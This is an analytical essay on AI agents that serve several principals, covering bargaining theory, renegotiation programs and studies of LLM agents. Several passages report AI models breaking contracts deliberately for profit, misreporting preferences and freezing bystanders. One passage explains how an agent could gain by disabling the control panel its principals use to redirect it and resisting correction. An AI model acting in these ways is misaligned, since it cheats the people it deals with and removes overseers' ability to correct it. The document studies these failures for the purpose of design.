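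Suppose the cake looks red, and Bob can give Alice something worth 15 to each of them in exchange for half of it. She ends up with 35 instead of the 30 she would have had under the original plan, and he ends up with 5 instead of nothing. If they can count on making this kind of trade whoever wins, each expects 32 at the start. If the loser can instead demand half the cake without giving anything in return, each expects 20 (own calculation). Compared with the original plan, the freedom to change the deal raises what each of them expects by 5 when changes require consent, and lowers it by 7 when they don't.

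### Who pays for a mistaken belief

The agent in the rain example makes no more drinks than before. The principals gain only according to their own forecasts, which can't both be right. If the true probability of rain is 0.8, the coffee principal can expect 14.86 and the tea principal only 5.14 (own calculation), which is less than he could expect from equal shares.

A long-running agent would settle such bets repeatedly. If it rained on eight days out of ten and the principals kept to their daily forecasts of 0.8 and 0.2, the tea principal's weight would fall from 0.5 to about 0.0002 (own calculation). In an interview about this work, Critch told Filan (2020) that he does not regard the result as a recommendation and that he worries about people signing up to such a system because of false beliefs. He sees a trade-off between cooperation and fairness. Letting people bet on their own beliefs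 makes a shared system more attractive at the outset, so they are less likely to walk away and build rival systems, but it also rewards whoever was better informed.

Critch and Russell require each principal to know what the other believes and not want to revise their own beliefs in response. A tea principal who learned that the coffee principal had seen a satellite image would no longer think rain unlikely, and would want to call off the bet. Critch used the interview itself as an example. If he had assumed that the recording software respected his privacy, while Filan knew that it didn't, he would have agreed to a plan that was good for Filan and bad for him. Critch hopes people will design ways for the parties to share what they know before they hand over control.

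The best argument for letting principals reopen a deal is that one of them may have lost because the other was hiding something. That principal has a much better claim to a new deal than one who lost because of bad weather, but a rule that never let anyone reopen a deal would treat them alike.

### Choosing what stays open

A consent rule prevents losses from a takeover. As in the gem game, the result of waiting depends on the default. The coffee principal loses at most 0.9 by waiting a turn if she directs the agent unless she agrees otherwise, but waiting can leave her with only 10 if the agent stays in TC until both agree (own calculation). The rule also protects the winnings of a bet, but it doesn't protect the seller who has already spent $8,000.

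The seller needs a price agreed in advance and a promise not to renegotiate it, but the buyer may not want to make that promise. The buyer makes $7,000 with the binding option at $15,000, but $9,000 or $10,000 with no contract, because it then gets an unadapted unit for almost nothing. In the experiment, buyers signed because refusing would have left them with zero. The option works only if its price is above $10,000, because at a lower price the buyer would take even an unadapted unit. The buyer prefers the option to a free unadapted unit only if the price is below $12,000 (own calculation). At a price of $11,000, the buyer makes $11,000 and the seller $3,000. A seller who insisted on $15,000 would have to offer the buyer something for signing.

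Forbidding renegotiation can also prevent a worthwhile sale. Suppose the adapted unit might turn out to be worth only $14,000 to the buyer. The buyer then won't pay $15,000 for it, and the contract forbids any other sale, so the unit goes to waste. If an unadapted unit is still worth $10,000, the binding option gives the buyer and seller more in total than no contract only if the chance of this outcome is below about 18 per cent (own calculation). When it happens, both would gain from dropping the ban on renegotiation, which makes the ban hard to keep. Yao and colleagues recommend a binding option only to parties who can commit to it.

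Another remedy is to let whoever invests set the price. When Yao and colleagues had AI buyers invest and bargain with a simple pricing program, Opus and Sol chose the most profitable investment in all 768 decisions. They invested when they set the price and spent nothing when the program set it. Two smaller models did poorly when they set the price. The best choices would have earned $137,000 on average. Given only the rules, Claude Haiku 5.5 earned $31,800 less than that and GPT-5.6 Luna earned $88,900 less. The right to set the price is therefore worth much less to a principal whose AI agent bargains poorly.

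Limits on what a stronger party may reopen are a compromise between forbidding all changes and allowing them all. Zhang and Xu's *Delegation Rights* (2026) analyses a case in which a user sets up an AI agent to work inside her account on an online platform, and the agent's provider adapts it to that platform. If the platform can then block automated access at will, it can demand a share of what the user and provider have built, so both of them invest too little. But an unconditional right to use such agents would give the provider too little reason to prevent security and privacy harms to other people.

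Zhang and Xu propose that the platform should lose its right to refuse an agent only when the agent meets set requirements, such as the user's authorisation, auditable records and limits on the load it creates. The platform could still block an agent for failing these requirements, but not merely for being automated. This prevents opportunistic vetoes while keeping those that protect others. Their simulations illustrate the mechanism but do not estimate its effect in any real dispute.

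Two principals could write similar limits into their deal. If the tea principal has an even chance of gaining power, and could then demand equal shares but no more, the coffee principal expects 14.05 from waiting instead of 10 (own calculation). When no gem or change of taste is expected, this is still less than the 19 she gets from locking in CC, so limiting the size of a change reduces her loss but doesn't remove it.

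Limiting the grounds for renegotiation suits the weather bet better. The principals could agree to reopen a settled bet only if one of them concealed a forecast, which would protect an honest winner and still give a deceived loser a remedy. Losers would have a reason to claim they were deceived, so before signing, the principals should record what each of them knows about the weather.

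## Whether principals and their agents reach later deals and keep them

Rules for reopening a deal help principals only if they reach a second deal and keep it. In the calculations so far, we have mostly assumed that principals make and carry out any later trade that would benefit them both. They can fail to do so even if the agent has kept every option open, because they may hide what the trade is worth to them, insist on incompatible terms, or expect each other to cheat.

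### Bargaining with private valuations

Suppose the agent is still in TC in turn 1, and the tea principal wants to buy the right to direct it from then on. The right is worth between $0 and $100 to him, and the coffee principal would lose between $0 and $100 by giving it up. Each knows only their own figure and thinks the other's is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. A sale can benefit both whenever his figure is higher than hers.

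The coffee principal and the tea principal each write down a price in secret. If his bid is at least as high as her asking price, they trade at the average of the two prices. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed this procedure, a sealed-bid double auction, in 1983. In its linear equilibrium, the coffee principal asks for two-thirds of her cost plus $25, so her asking prices start at $25. If the tea principal raises his bid b by a dollar, he becomes slightly more likely to trade, but pays 50 cents more in every trade he would have made anyway. These effects balance when his profit on the extra trade, v − b, equals (b − 25)/2, where v is what the purchase is worth to him. He therefore bids two-thirds of v plus $8.33. By the same reasoning, her rule is the best response to his.

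With these two rules, they trade only if his value exceeds her cost by at least $25, a quarter of the range. For example, if the right is worth $70 to him and costs her $50, he bids $55 and she asks for $58.33, so they don't trade and lose a gain of $20.

If the range is scaled to run from 0 to 1, a gap of size d between value and cost has density 1 − d, so the average gain is the integral of d(1 − d). This is 1/6 over all worthwhile trades (d from 0 to 1) and 9/64 over the trades that happen (d from 1/4 to 1). The principals therefore get 27/32, or about 84 per cent, of the possible gains. They miss nearly half of the worthwhile trades, but these are the least valuable ones.

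A better procedure would not help. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when the two figures are independent and their ranges overlap, no procedure can meet all of these conditions:

- The parties trade whenever the buyer's value is above the seller's cost, and only then.
- Each acts in their own interest, given what they privately know.
- Each takes part voluntarily after learning their own figure.
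- Nobody outside the deal pays a subsidy.

They also showed that in the evenly spread case, no procedure without a subsidy gains more on average than the linear equilibrium.

Both principals would be honest if the buyer paid the seller's stated cost and the seller received the buyer's stated value, because neither could then get a better price by lying. But in the $70 and $50 example, the buyer would pay $50 and the seller would receive $70, so someone else would have to supply a $20 subsidy. The average subsidy is $16.67, which equals the entire average gain from trade (own calculation).

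The theorem applies to any mediator, including a shared agent that asks both principals for their figures, but not to every trade. In the gem game, both principals know that the gem is worth far more to her than the agent's coffee, so the ranges don't overlap and a fixed price would work. Principals who sign before they know their figures can also do better. If each pays a non-refundable $8.33 into a fund at signing, the fund covers the subsidy on average (own calculation).

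Later trade also depends on what the agent does by default. Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed in 1987 that co-owners with roughly equal shares can avoid the loss. If the agent stays in TC until both principals agree to a change, each has half of its output. Either might buy the other's half or sell their own, so neither has such a one-sided reason to misstate their figure. Each can write down a bid, and the higher bidder buys the other's half at a price between the two bids. With suitable payments, every worthwhile sale can go through as long as each principal starts with at least about 21 per cent of the output (own calculation). An agent that waits in TC can make later trade easier, but the coffee principal has to give up any right to send it to CC on her own.

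### AI agents usually agree, but slowly

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) tested language models on an easier problem, in which only one side has private information. A buyer who knows whether demand will be high or low negotiates a quantity and a payment with a seller who doesn't. If they fail to agree within ten rounds, both get nothing. The prompts explained the payoffs and how much value each side would lose with each round of delay, but not how to bargain. The table shows the results of 2,160 negotiations in which each of nine models played against itself.

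| | AI agents | Theoretical benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in agreement | 98.9% | 100% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| Share of possible gains, ignoring delay | 95.4% | 100% |
| Share of possible gains, after discounting for delay | 66.2% | 96.4% |

Delay accounts for most of the lost gains. The strongest models found contracts that captured 98.9 per cent of the possible gains, compared with 91.0 per cent for the weakest, but took longer to find them. After discounting for delay, both groups achieved about 65 per cent.

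How much this matters depends on how long a round takes. Liang and Xu treat the discounted figure as a stress test because AI agents can exchange offers in seconds. If people have to approve every offer, a round could take as long as a turn in the drinks example. Even then, reaching the gem trade two turns late would lower the coffee principal's expected total from 106.48 to about 89.5, still above the 19 she gets if the agent specialises at once (own calculation).

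The weakest models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 per cent for mid-tier models and none for the strongest. A consent rule can't protect a principal whose representative agrees to losses by mistake. An automatic check on profit before signing would catch these cases.

A principal's likely share of the gains depends on which model bargains for them. When a model played against itself, the buyer got on average 40 per cent with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's. The strongest models in the study were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max, so these shares may not hold for newer ones. But a principal who expects a poor share from later bargaining has less reason to pay to keep an option open.

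### Programs that renegotiate after a clash

Talks can fail even when everybody knows exactly what each outcome is worth. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives the example of two AI assistants arranging a meeting. If both choose slot 1, the first principal gets 3 and the second gets 1. If both choose slot 2, these payoffs are reversed. If both choose slot 3, each principal gets 1. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0.

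Each principal submits a computer program that can read the other's code before it chooses. A principal who thinks the other will probably give way still does best to submit "always choose my slot", even though being able to read the code ought to help. If both principals think this, they both submit that program and never meet.

A renegotiation program keeps its original demand and adds a fallback:

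1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it follows its original instructions.
2. It works out what would happen if both programs followed their original instructions.
3. If the result is inefficient, it compares the improvements that the two programs propose.
4. If they propose the same improvement, it plays its part in that. Otherwise it follows its original instructions.

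Two programs that each demand their own slot but propose slot 3 as the improvement will meet in slot 3. Each principal gets 1 instead of 0 without lowering their demand. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that adding some fallback of this kind never makes a principal expect to do worse, provided they are certain the other program won't punish them for it.

The principals could still disagree about which improvement to adopt. In the paper's solution, each program announces a set of acceptable improvements, which can depend on the other program's set. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks one of the best outcomes in the overlap. Under similar assumptions about beliefs, principals are always willing to include enough outcomes to guarantee each of them the lowest payoff they get in any efficient outcome. This pair of payoffs is called the Pareto meet minimum, or PMM. In the meeting example, the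 efficient outcomes are slots 1 and 2, and each principal gets 1 in the slot that is worse for them, so the PMM is 1 each.

A principal can safely offer this much because the offer never gives the other principal more than they would have got by conceding completely, so they gain nothing by holding out for it.

In the drinks example, the PMM can be a very weak guarantee. If the principals get no agent when they fail to agree, every efficient policy divides 20 discounted drinks, and the worst division for a principal leaves them with only one. An agent that stays in TC gives each principal ten. But if the tea principal has found the gem and the principals are arguing only over its price, every efficient outcome gives the coffee principal the gem, so the guarantee secures nearly all of the gain (own calculation). Renegotiation programs therefore help much more with a trade like the gem than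 with dividing the drinks.

### Why more rounds may not help

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that renegotiating repeatedly, each time starting from the last improvement, may achieve almost nothing, even if both sides gain in every round.

Suppose the two drinkers start at the PMM of one cup each and have ten rounds. Each believes the other will keep raising their offer and will probably concede almost everything in the last round, so each should concede as little as the rules allow. If each concedes a hundredth of a cup per round, they finish with 1.1 cups each (own calculation). Each is wrong about the other, but nothing in the procedure corrects the mistake before the talks end. The proof works for any number of rounds and any margin above the PMM, however small.

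This means that repeated renegotiation will fail under some beliefs that the theory allows, though not under all of them. Strulovici's more optimistic result, in which frequent offers lead to efficient contracts, assumes that the parties play an equilibrium and so have correct expectations of each other's strategies. Two AI agents bargaining for the first time may not have correct expectations.

### Keeping the option to renegotiate this way

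An AI agent that commits itself too early can lose the ability to use a renegotiation program. The Center on Long-Term Risk, where the 2025 paper's three authors worked, published a research agenda on this danger in 2026. The agenda covers renegotiation programs and other safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies.

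In one of its examples, two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of a resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in their demands before they see that the two are incompatible. Such a commitment is an irreversible move within the bargaining and has the same effect as sending the agent to CC. Developers could also cause the problem by accident, for example through a seemingly prudent rule that an AI must never change its values without human approval. That rule could block one kind of safe improvement if the humans can't be reached.

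Waiting can also be risky. DiGiovanni suggests in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* that an agent might make some partial commitments early but delay choosing a single program until it has learned more. Its counterpart may commit first during the delay. Some safe improvements arguably work only if an agent adopts them before any other bargaining commitment, so an agent that postponed all commitments could lose them.

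The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models endorse hasty commitments. So far it reports only anecdotal evidence that most models reason poorly about these methods. It also identifies weaknesses in the 2025 result. Agents may be unable to verify how another program would have responded to different commitments. The published algorithm offers its fallback unconditionally, which leaves it open to exploitation, and the apparent fix still needs a formal check. The 2025 paper assumes that the parties know each other's payoffs, so it cannot also solve the problem of private valuations.

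### Taking the gem and keeping the agent

In the gem trade, the coffee principal could take the gem, then keep the agent and send it to CC, which is worth 18 cups to her from that point. If the tea principal expects this, he keeps the gem.

Reversing the order would help here. If he gets the agent first, he gains nothing by keeping a gem that is worthless to him, and she has nothing else he could demand in exchange. But most goods are worth something to both sides, so whoever delivers second usually has a reason to cheat.

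Repeated dealings can remove that reason. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, use a standard prisoner's dilemma in which two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A player who defects while the other cooperates gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. In a single round, each does better by defecting whatever the other does. Now suppose that another round follows each one with probability δ, and that both cooperate until somebody defects, then defect for good. Cooperating is worth 2/(1 − δ), and defecting now is worth 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is therefore stable if δ is at least 1/2. In general, the condition is

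δ ≥ (temptation − reward) / (temptation − punishment)

where the temptation is the payoff from defecting alone, the reward is the payoff when both cooperate, and the punishment is the payoff when both defect. With the drinkers' discount factor of 0.9, the threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.56 (own calculation). The players must also not know which round is the last, because nothing deters them from defecting in that round, and the expectation of this undermines every earlier one.

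The coffee principal would give up 18 cups only if she expected later trades worth at least two cups per turn, which is all the coffee the agent can make. If she owed the other principal only one cup, later trades worth about 0.11 cups per turn would be enough (own calculation). Repetition therefore protects a series of small exchanges much better than one permanent handover. An agent that keeps its options open makes such a series possible, because the principals still have something to trade next time.

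### AI agents that sign contracts and break them

Current AI agents often break promises when they can profit from it. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) introduced *ContractSim*, a test suite in which a supplier makes regular deliveries to a customer and nobody enforces the contract. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol each played both roles under 180 prepared contracts. Their opponents included a program that keeps to the contract as long as the other side does.

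Against this honest opponent, the models broke the contract in 16 to 90 per cent of games, depending on the model and role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate. As a customer, it typically withheld the final payment after receiving all the goods, just as the coffee principal might take the gem and keep the agent. This earned it about 6 per cent more than an honest customer would have earned (own calculation).

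Breaches remained common even when the contracts were easy to fulfil, so difficulty doesn't explain them. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classed 93.6 per cent of customer breaches and 55.6 per cent of supplier breaches as deliberate.

The prompts had told the models only to maximise their own utility. When Sajja and Zimmermann added instructions not to break the contract first, or told the models about repeated dealings, the rate fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent. The most compliant models were then about as reliable as the honest supplier program, which failed in 2.8 per cent of games. However, customers' earnings fell towards those of the honest program, and suppliers' earnings fell well below them. A principal who writes the prompt therefore has a financial reason to leave the instruction out.

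The game didn't allow renegotiation after signing, so it can't show whether agents would rather change a bad contract than break it. One Claude Opus 5 supplier delivered as agreed until the remaining payments no longer covered its costs, then stopped. A new price might have kept the supplier delivering. When the models negotiated their own contracts, they included no clauses for contingencies such as failed deliveries.

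### What makes agents keep their promises

Automatic enforcement works better, at least for simple promises. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, had pairs of models cross a board of coloured squares. Each player held chips of one colour and might need the other to pay for some moves. When promises to pay were not binding, the models failed to keep 32 per cent of them on average, sometimes because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for Qwen-3-30B.

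The researchers then let the players negotiate a contract before the game. In one version, a judge model turned the agreement into code that transferred the chips automatically. This raised the players' combined score from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum. In another version, the agreement stayed in ordinary language and the judge decided each turn whether it covered a move. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal in 79 per cent of games with the coded contract, 61 per cent with no contract and 46 per cent with the ordinary-language contract.

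The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, typically too few to finish. Players with ordinary-language contracts proposed about half as many further trades as players with the other kind. When they refused a trade, they usually said that the existing contract made it unnecessary, although it didn't. An incomplete first deal can discourage agents from making the later deals that would complete it. The size of this effect is uncertain because the models were mostly older or smaller, and each played against itself, usually only once per board.

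Tewolde and colleagues compared four methods that can, in theory, support cooperation between selfish players. The six models they tested consistently defected in one-off games. The researchers then tried repeating the game with the same partner, showing each player the partner's record, letting players hand their decision to a mediator, and letting them sign contracts for payments that depended on what each player did. Contracts and mediators worked best, while cooperation based on repetition fell sharply when partners varied.

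This is fairly good news for two principals who share an agent, because they deal with the same partner each time and the agent can act as the mediator. They could instruct it to obey the coffee principal until she receives the gem, and the tea principal after that. If neither could cancel this instruction alone, the tea principal would no longer have to trust the coffee principal.

### Which obstacles the agent can ease

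An agent that keeps its options open helps most when the principals make incompatible demands. If they can't agree, it keeps making one drink for each of them, and they can try again next turn. They have nothing left to agree on if the agent has already gone to CC. An agent that stops work during a dispute gives each principal a reason to threaten a long dispute.

A shared agent can enforce a promise about its own work, but only if the principals design it to do so. MP-AUP, Turner's reward rule for several principals, doesn't include such enforcement. Its option term rewards the agent for staying useful to both principals, which gives the agent a reason to avoid an instruction that binds it to one of them. The agent also can't enforce a promise about something outside its control. If the tea principal promises to deliver the gem next month, the agent can at most hold back its own side of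 the exchange until he does.

Private information is the hardest obstacle for the agent to ease. Staying in TC can help by giving the principals a more even starting point, but flexibility doesn't make them reveal what a trade is worth to them. An agent that had learned both valuations from the principals' messages could propose the right price, but the principals would then have good reason to stop confiding in it.

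The coffee principal should therefore count a later trade at less than its full value when she decides whether the agent should wait. The earlier break-even value of 28 coffees for the gem holds only if the trade is certain to go through. If she keeps the agent when the trade fails, the gem has to be worth more than 38 coffees if the trade would go through half the time, and more than 118 if it would go through one time in ten (own calculation).

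## Stating aims, redirecting the agent, and agents that block each other

Two principals can bargain well and keep every promise but still fail to trade through their agent. The agent may be working from a false account of what they want, there may be no way to give it new instructions, or it may block another agent. Turner listed all three as problems that MP-AUP does not address.

### A principal who exaggerates

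MP-AUP needs each principal's utility function. The obvious way to get it is to ask, but the coffee principal can then gain by exaggerating how much she values coffee. With θ = 0.6, p = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the agent stays in TC if she reports truthfully. If she reports that a coffee is worth 10 to her instead of 1, her share of the total weight rises from 0.6 to 6/(6 + 0.4), or about 0.94. The agent moves to CC because her weight is now above 0.74. If nobody redirects the agent, she gets 19 cups instead of 10 and the tea principal gets 1 instead of 10. Reporting anything above about 1.9 times the true value is enough to send the agent to CC (own calculation).

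The lie works because the principals agreed on θ assuming honest units. If she had exaggerated before they settled θ, and the tea principal had known it, he could have insisted on a lower weight for her. He can also exaggerate in return. If both exaggerate tenfold, the lies cancel out. If there is no upper limit, whoever reports the larger number gets their way.

Normalisation stops this kind of lie from working. If the agent rescales every report so that a principal's best state is worth 2 per turn and her worst is worth 0, multiplying the report by ten changes nothing. But the coffee principal can still lie about the state in between, by claiming that one cup is worthless to her and only two have any value. The reward in TC then falls from 3.11 to 2.44, while CC stays at 2.53, so the agent leaves TC for CC. With this lie, she needs a weight of only 0.58 to get the agent to CC, instead of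 0.74 (own calculation).

Another common normalisation, which makes each principal's values add up to the same total, makes things worse here. She can claim that one cup is worth nothing and move those points to CC, and the lie succeeds at any weight above 0.48 (own calculation). Both methods also erase real differences in how much people care, so somebody with a mild preference for coffee counts as much as somebody desperate for tea, unless θ corrects for it.

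### What Gibbard's theorem rules out

A better formula cannot solve this in general. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in the 1970s that procedures for making a joint choice almost always reward some people for misreporting. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, applied his result to AI agents. They call a procedure straightforward if each person has one strategy that is best whatever the others do. Under Gibbard's theorem, a straightforward procedure has to be one of these, or a lottery between them:

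- a choice between only two possible outcomes
- a choice that one person makes alone, from some fixed set of options.

The tea and coffee agent could hold such a lottery, obeying the coffee principal with probability 0.6 and the tea principal otherwise. Neither can gain by lying, because a principal's report matters only if that principal wins the draw. She expects 11.8 cups and he expects 8.2 (own calculation), and in a one-off deal nothing is lost. But the agent then keeps TC open only if the winner wants it to, so it ignores the loser's reasons for waiting.

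This kind of lottery has appeared in work on training language models. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) derives it as a limiting case of training on anonymous human feedback. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) treats full protection against lying as usually too restrictive and instead limits how much a group can gain by lying.

AI agents that report preferences for their principals may find profitable lies on their own. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), language models ranked the partners they wanted under several matching procedures. Under the Boston mechanism, which people can manipulate, the models often misreported their preferences when they knew everyone else's, and some got better matches at others' expense. Under a more complicated procedure that can also be manipulated, their lies often backfired.

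### Making a lie expensive

In a multi-principal assistance game, one agent serves several people but cannot see what each of them wants. In the version Fickinger, Critch and colleagues analyse, each person first does some of the work while the agent watches. The agent infers their preferences from what they do, then acts to maximise the sum of their rewards.

People can lie through their work as well as in words, by acting as if they like something more than they do. The researchers showed that for one widely used inference method, a computer can quickly find the misleading demonstration that works best, so the difficulty of finding one doesn't prevent this kind of lying. They give the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. In less than a day, pranksters trained it to make racist comments by feeding it extreme ones.

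Fickinger and colleagues' remedy relies on work having consequences for the person who does it. They write β for how much a person cares about the results of their own demonstration, relative to the results of what the agent does later. If rewards are whole numbers no larger than M, every procedure becomes straightforward once β is greater than M. In a one-step task, a dishonest demonstration loses at least one unit of reward, which is multiplied by β, and can gain at most M. If rewards need not be whole numbers, β has to exceed M divided by the smallest gap between anyone's best and next-best reward. They call such a procedure "collegial". They suggest that Tay would have been safe if it had learned from people's work accounts, where a racist post has consequences for the person who writes it, though nobody has tested this.

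Even a small β reduces the incentive to lie. Suppose three people vote on what their robot should do, with ties broken at random. One of them values the three options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two have voted for her second and third choices respectively. An honest vote produces a three-way tie, worth 0.33 to her on average, while a vote for her second choice wins outright and is worth 0.4, so she lies. If β is 1, she also gets the value of the option she voted for. Honesty is then worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and lying 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so she tells the truth (own calculation). Across all preferences whose values add up to 1, raising β from 0 to 1 cuts the share open to manipulation from a third to a ninth.

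The condition is demanding for an agent that will serve for a long time. Suppose the principals run the machine themselves for a trial period, and by lying the coffee principal loses one cup in every turn of the trial but raises her later total from 1 to 19. The trial has to last at least ten turns before lying no longer benefits her. If γ is 0.99, so that the agent's later work matters much more, it has to last at least 109 turns (own calculation). In an earlier paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) also mention charging each person for the losses their report causes others, which requires principals who can pay.

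Honest demonstrations also show only each principal's favourite option, which is a serious problem for keeping options open. The coffee principal will demonstrate two coffees and the tea principal two teas. Neither will ever demonstrate one of each (TC), so the agent never learns how good that compromise would be. The later Fickinger paper notes this problem and proposes a second procedure, in which the agent carries out a person's chosen action only the first time that person picks it. Impatient people then name their options in order, from best to worst. The agent gives an option more points the earlier people pick it, and chooses partly by points and partly at random. With the three drink states, it would pick TC only about 30 per cent of the time (own calculation). A ranking still does not show how much more a person values one option than another, and the guarantee on total welfare weakens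 as the number of options grows.

### An agent that nobody can redirect

An agent that can make tea doesn't help a principal who wants tea if he can't tell it to make some. MP-AUP doesn't account for this, because attainable utility measures what the agent could do, regardless of whether anyone can make it do so.

Suppose the principals redirect the agent through a control panel in the kitchen. If the agent unplugs the panel, it can still make either drink, so both attainable utilities in TC stay at 19 and the reward stays at 3.11. The formula treats p as fixed, which assumes redirection is as likely with the panel unplugged as before, so an MP-AUP agent would give up nothing to keep the panel working. In the assistance game behind the formula, the agent expects 14.26 from waiting for instructions and 11.8 if none can ever arrive, so it should give up as much as 2.46 to keep the panel working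 (own calculation).

The agent may even have a reason to unplug the panel. Under its present reward, a turn in TC is worth 3.11 and a turn in TT only 1.69. If the agent can foresee that the tea principal will send it to TT, and it judges that future by its present reward, it does better if his instruction never arrives.

Turner and colleagues concede in their 2022 paper that an agent trying to keep its abilities as great as possible may stop people from correcting it so that it can keep pursuing its current objective. It may also wander too far away for people to reach it easily. Their theorems exclude both cases by assuming that the human can always communicate the whole objective in a single turn. MP-AUP lacks AUP's penalty on gains in ability, which would discourage some of this behaviour.

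One possible fix is to count a principal's attainable utility only while that principal can still give the agent an instruction that takes effect. At θ = 0.6, cutting off the tea principal would then lower the reward in TC from 3.11 to 2.27 (own calculation), so the agent would have an incentive to keep his access open. But access is hard to define, because a tea principal whom the agent has misled about what it is doing still has a working panel but no reason to use it.

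### Who may give the new instruction

If the principals disagree and the coffee principal presses "CC" while the tea principal presses "TT", the agent needs a rule for whose instruction to follow.

*MPAC*, the proposed protocol for agents with different owners, includes such rules. A program called the coordinator keeps the official record. Agents announce what they plan to do and which resources they will touch, and the coordinator reports a conflict if two plans overlap. At first, only an owner or an appointed arbiter may settle the conflict. Once somebody escalates it, only an arbiter or the person or agent it was escalated to may settle it. Participants get only the roles that the session's policy allows, so nobody can become an arbiter by claiming to be one. In the stricter of two modes, an agent may not make a change until the coordinator has authorised it. This is the right mode for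 an irreversible move such as going to CC.

These rules need some adapting for one shared agent. If both drinkers are owners, the rule on who may settle a conflict does not by itself stop either from settling it in their own favour. To prevent that, they would have to require both signatures or appoint an arbiter. In one of the protocol's demonstrations, the arbiter was a language model, so the principals should also decide whether they would accept one.

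Under MPAC, if a conflict is still unsettled at a deadline, the coordinator freezes the disputed resource and rejects further changes to it. For the drinks agent, this means staying in TC. But a freeze favours whoever prefers things as they are. Suppose the deal entitles the coffee principal to an immediate move to CC. The tea principal can in effect reopen the deal by objecting, letting the deadline pass and getting tea for as long as the freeze lasts. MPAC can eventually force an old conflict closed, which limits the damage. A better safeguard would be an arbiter who first checks whether the deal already authorises the move, and rejects the objection if it does.

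The protocol is still a draft. Its developers tested it with 66 attempts to get around the rules, including appointing oneself arbiter and changing frozen resources. However, the protocol assumes an honest coordinator and only partly deals with participants who lie. That assumption is especially weak when two principals share one agent, because if the agent also ran the coordinator, it would decide which of its own instructions were valid.

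### Loyal agents that get in each other's way

Turner's remaining problem arises when each principal has a separate agent. One agent may keep its own options open while blocking the other's. For example, if agent A serves the coffee principal and locks the only kettle in a cupboard that only A can unlock, A can still make tea but agent B can't.

This can happen even when every agent does what its principal wants. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* distinguishes control problems, where an agent does not follow its principal's objective, from cooperation problems, where agents that do follow their principals' objectives reach a bad outcome together. In its example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway worth 6 and a beach road worth 2. If both choose the same road, each loses 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the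 other does, so both take it and get 3 each. Their total is 6, although splitting up would have given them 8 (own calculation).

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measured how often an assistant that helps one person takes options away from somebody else. They used empowerment, which is the amount of information that a person's actions carry about what happens next. A bystander's four possible moves carry two bits if each leads to a different place, and none if they all lead to the same place because a box blocks every way out. The researchers trained an assistant and counted it as disempowerment when the bystander had less empowerment than they would have had if the assistant had acted at random.

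The Disempower-Grid test worlds are five-by-five grids with walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal, and get a new one when they arrive. Some assistants learned to maximise the user's empowerment, and others to help the user reach their goal. The table shows the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

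| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Helps with user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The objective made no significant difference when the assistant was weak, but a very large one when it was powerful. With more capability, the goal-directed assistant did more harm, while the one that calculated the user's empowerment did less. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-directed assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference, and so kept freezing the bystander whenever they came near the user. The empowerment calculation assumed that the bystander moves at random, so it already allowed for those movements.

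The percentages are weak evidence of how often this would happen in a home or an office, because the grids are cramped and the program that generated them always placed boxes next to the user, so there was always something to clear away. The comparison with a random assistant also includes failures to help. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner and the trained assistant left the box where it was, whereas a random one would sometimes have moved it.

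AUP can miss this kind of harm because it measures the assistant's own ability to reach its auxiliary goals. An assistant loses very little of that ability if it can freeze and release a bystander at will, or if it holds the key to the kettle cupboard. Yang and colleagues make this argument in general terms and did not train an AUP agent in their grids. AUP would detect some of the harm if a random auxiliary goal depended on where the bystander stood. Empowerment can also miss harm, because it ignores what people want. A principal who wants tea but can choose only between two mugs of coffee still has some influence over the outcome.

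Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where the user-only assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result. They weighted the two people equally and say there is no correct answer about whom to favour.

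In Turner's setting the principals would answer that question by negotiating θ. The bystander in Disempower-Grid cannot negotiate, because the assistant serves only the user. The bystander also follows a fixed route-finding program and never adapts, complains or offers anything in return. Two principals who each have an agent are better placed, because the tea principal can bargain for the kettle. MP-AUP could support that bargain if its option term counted the tea he could get from any agent, including his own. A protocol such as MPAC could flag the clash over the kettle before either agent took it, but only if both agents had joined the session and announced their plans. It could not flag a clash with a visitor who wanted tea but had no agent in the session.
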